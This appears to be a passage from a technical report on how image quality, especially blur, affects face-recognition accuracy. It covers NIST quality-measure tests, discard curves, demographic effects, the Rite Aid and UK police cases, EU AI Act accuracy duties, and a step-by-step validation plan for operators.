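The method needs a measuring program that responds to real blur as it does to blur added by software. NIST's evaluation of defect-detection programs offers a direct check. Developers submit programs that estimate properties such as head angle, exposure, compression and resolution, and NIST runs them on images the developers have never seen. Yang and colleagues explain that NIST establishes the true values in three ways: by placing the camera at a known angle, by having people measure the image, and by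 adding a known amount of a defect with software. NIST can then compare a program's estimate of blur with the amount NIST added.

The original 2023 report covered only software blur. In an August 2025 supplement, Yang and colleagues also divide the blur strength σ by the distance between the eyes and add 1,772 outdoor video frames blurred by turbulent air. The table gives rank correlations between the amount of blur and the resolution each program reported. A perfect program would score −1, because reported resolution should always fall as blur rises.

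| Program | Software blur (σ) | Software blur relative to eye distance | Blur from turbulent air |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neurotechnology 005 | −0.74 | −0.85 | −0.90 |
| QazSmartVision.AI 000 | −0.84 | −0.96 | −0.80 |
| Secunet 003 | −0.82 | −0.68 | −0.61 |
| ROC 008 | −0.73 | −0.80 | −0.11 |
| Idemia 003 | −0.80 | −0.82 | +0.33 |
| Dermalog 002 | −0.76 | −0.83 | +0.35 |

All six programs track software blur fairly well. Two also track blur in the outdoor frames, but the Idemia and Dermalog programs tended to report higher resolution when the air was more turbulent. Anyone who used the Idemia or Dermalog program to place a long-range picture on a blur curve could put it at the wrong end.

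The outdoor test isolates the effect of blur less well than the software test. NIST measured turbulence in the air, but the blur in a frame also depends on the distance and the moment it was captured. The lighting was uneven too. Heat from the ground causes the turbulence, so the most turbulent frames may also have the strongest sun, and hard shadows could raise a measure that relies on edges. The same confusion misled researchers in the 2008 edge-density study. Even so, a program used outdoors has to cope with sun and blur together.

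A preliminary study, *NIST FATE Quality Specific Image Defect Detection (SIDD)* (Yang, 2025), shows that the similarity scores of mated pairs fall as measured blur rises from under 1% to between 3% and 4% of the distance between the eyes. This supports using a blur curve for software blur, but a curve made by varying one factor at a time does not predict the combined effect of several defects in a real image.

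### What a discard curve measures

The international standard ISO/IEC 29794-5 defines checks for individual defects in face images and a unified quality score. Its reference software, OFIQ, uses the Secunet program in the table above as its resolution measure. Passport offices and border agencies can use such checks to tell people to open their eyes or face the camera.

NIST tests a unified score by discarding the images with the lowest scores and recalculating the miss rate, which gives a curve of error against the share of images discarded. In Yang's example, eight probes have quality scores of 97, 94, 74, 68, 57, 32, 29 and 27, and the matcher misses the ones with scores of 74, 32 and 27.

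| Probes discarded | Misses among the rest | Miss rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 3 of 8 | 37.5% |
| 1 | 2 of 7 | 28.6% |
| 2 | 2 of 6 | 33.3% |
| 3 | 1 of 5 | 20.0% |

The second discard raises the miss rate because the probe with a quality of 29 would have matched. The probe with a quality of 74 passes the quality check but fails to match. NIST's *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Quality* calls the first mistake false rejection, which adds costs, and the second false acceptance, which leads to later recognition errors.

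In the main test, NIST compares airport webcam pictures with good visa portraits. It uses 15 accurate recognition algorithms and sets the threshold so that they miss 1% of mated pairs (two pictures of the same person). If the quality scores were perfect, discarding the worst 1% of webcam pictures would remove every miss, but some misses remain with the real scores. The real scores are better for identifying the least recognisable pictures than the worst 5%.

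An error curve can fall as low-quality images are discarded, even when most of those images would have matched. Suppose a system misses 10 of 1,000 travellers. An operator rejects the 50 images with the lowest quality scores, and 6 misses remain among the other 950. The miss rate has fallen from 1% to 0.6%, but 46 of the 50 rejected images would have matched. Whether that is acceptable depends on how easily the operator can take another picture.

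Quality checks can also reject more people from one group than another. The supplement by Yang and colleagues tests for this with immigration portraits taken with staff present and under consistent conditions. It compares the quality scores of people born in six regions of the world, separately for women and men. Because the photographs are all of high quality, a difference between groups probably comes from the quality program. If an operator set one quality threshold for everyone, the check would reject more travellers from the groups that score lower.

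### Equal scores, different defects

The error rate at a given unified score depends on the matcher and on the mix of defects in the images. For example, a sharp picture of a turned head and a blurred picture of a frontal face can both score 40. If a matcher misses 18% of the turned faces and 2% of the blurred ones, the miss rate at that score is 10% in a test set with equal numbers of each. At an entrance where every image with that score shows a turned head, the miss rate is 18%.

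A single quality score can still be useful for forecasting. An operator could photograph volunteers at the entrance, group the pictures by score and measure the misses in each group. The forecast would not need the cause of each miss, as long as the mix of defects stayed the same. To improve the pictures, the operator would need separate measures of blur, pose and lighting. NIST similarly suggests using single scores to trigger a new picture or spot differences between sites and seasons, and lists of separate defects to tell a photographer what to change.

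### Poor images in real systems

Real cases show what can go wrong in the process around the matcher, but they rarely contain the measurements needed to estimate what share of the errors was due to image quality.

In December 2023 the US Federal Trade Commission filed a complaint against Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain that had used face recognition to look for suspected shoplifters between 2012 and 2020. The Commission alleged that Rite Aid had enrolled tens of thousands of images, many of poor quality, from security cameras, employees' phones and news stories. It also alleged that the company had not tested the system's accuracy before using it, and that the system had produced thousands of false matches, which led employees to follow, search or publicly accuse customers. Rite Aid disputed the allegations but accepted a settlement that banned it from using face recognition for surveillance for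 five years.

The complaint is evidence of how Rite Aid allegedly ran its system. It does not measure the effect of blur or resolution, but it does point to a gap in the experiments. Most of them degrade the probe and search a gallery of good portraits, while Rite Aid allegedly had poor images in the gallery, where one bad picture can be compared with every customer who walks in.

The British case concerns the choice of settings. Wilding and Boffey report that police forces successfully lobbied to use a system known to be biased after complaining that a more accurate version produced fewer potential suspects. Their article suggests that users who want more leads may not keep a threshold recommended by a laboratory, but it does not measure the software's errors on poor images.

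In the Cognitec results, loosening the threshold increased false matches more for some groups than for others. At 0.90, no search for an unenrolled person returned a match in any group. At 0.80, the National Physical Laboratory found matches in 9.9% of such searches for Black women, 0.4% for Black men and none for white men. These tests used good photographs, so they don't show how the groups would compare on the poorer images that investigators often have.

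### What the EU's AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, treats remote biometric identification as high-risk where the law permits it. This category covers systems that identify people at a distance without their active involvement, such as those used to search for a person from a surveillance picture. It excludes systems used only to confirm that people are who they claim to be, such as passport gates.

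Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be appropriately accurate and robust, and to perform consistently throughout their life. They must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults in the system or its surroundings. The Act doesn't set a maximum miss rate or an amount of blur that a system must tolerate. The provider must declare the system's accuracy and the metrics used, and the instructions must describe known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect that accuracy. A degradation curve could supply part of that description.

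Organisations that use such a system must also make sure that any input data they control is relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose. Two competent people must separately confirm an identification before anyone acts on it, although EU or national law can lift this rule for police, border and asylum work if the rule would be disproportionate.

The Act originally set these high-risk duties to start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them for this category until 2 December 2027 at the latest. Operators therefore need to check the amended timetable as well as the original text.

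### A validation sequence for an operator

An operator can start with a cheap degradation test and add realism step by step:

1. **Fix the decision.** Write down the software version, the threshold, the gallery size and the highest acceptable rates of misses and false alerts. Decide in advance how to count rejected images.
2. **Run a degradation sweep.** Degrade whole photographs before detection and test the complete software at its fixed threshold. Use closely spaced levels of blur, noise, resolution and compression, then repeat the test with the combinations that the camera is likely to produce.
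3. **Survey the real images.** Draw a random sample from the cameras, including rejected frames. Measure face size, blur, exposure and head angle, and have people check some of the measurements by eye. If the sample lies outside the range of the sweep, extend the sweep.
4. **Test native low-quality images.** Photograph consenting volunteers with the actual cameras, at different distances and times of day, and search for them in a gallery of realistic size. Compare the misses with those that the sweep predicted. If they disagree, use the native images for the forecast and the sweep to look for causes.
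5. **Add the people.** Let operators take second pictures, mark eyes and review candidates as they would at work. Record every edit, and include searches in which the right person is missing from the gallery.
6. **Run a field trial.** Send volunteers through the system during ordinary operation, as the London and Cardiff test did, with staff ready to stop any action against them. Make the trial large enough for the claim. If the system misses none of 150 different enrolled people, the true miss rate could still be about 2%. To support a false alert rate below 1 in 10,000, the system would need to produce no false alerts for about 30,000 different unenrolled people.
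7. **Keep checking.** Repeat the relevant tests after a change of software, camera, lighting or threshold. Track quality scores and rejection rates between tests, since a sudden change may reveal a dirty lens or a camera that someone has knocked out of position. Agree beforehand on the error rate at which the system will be switched off.
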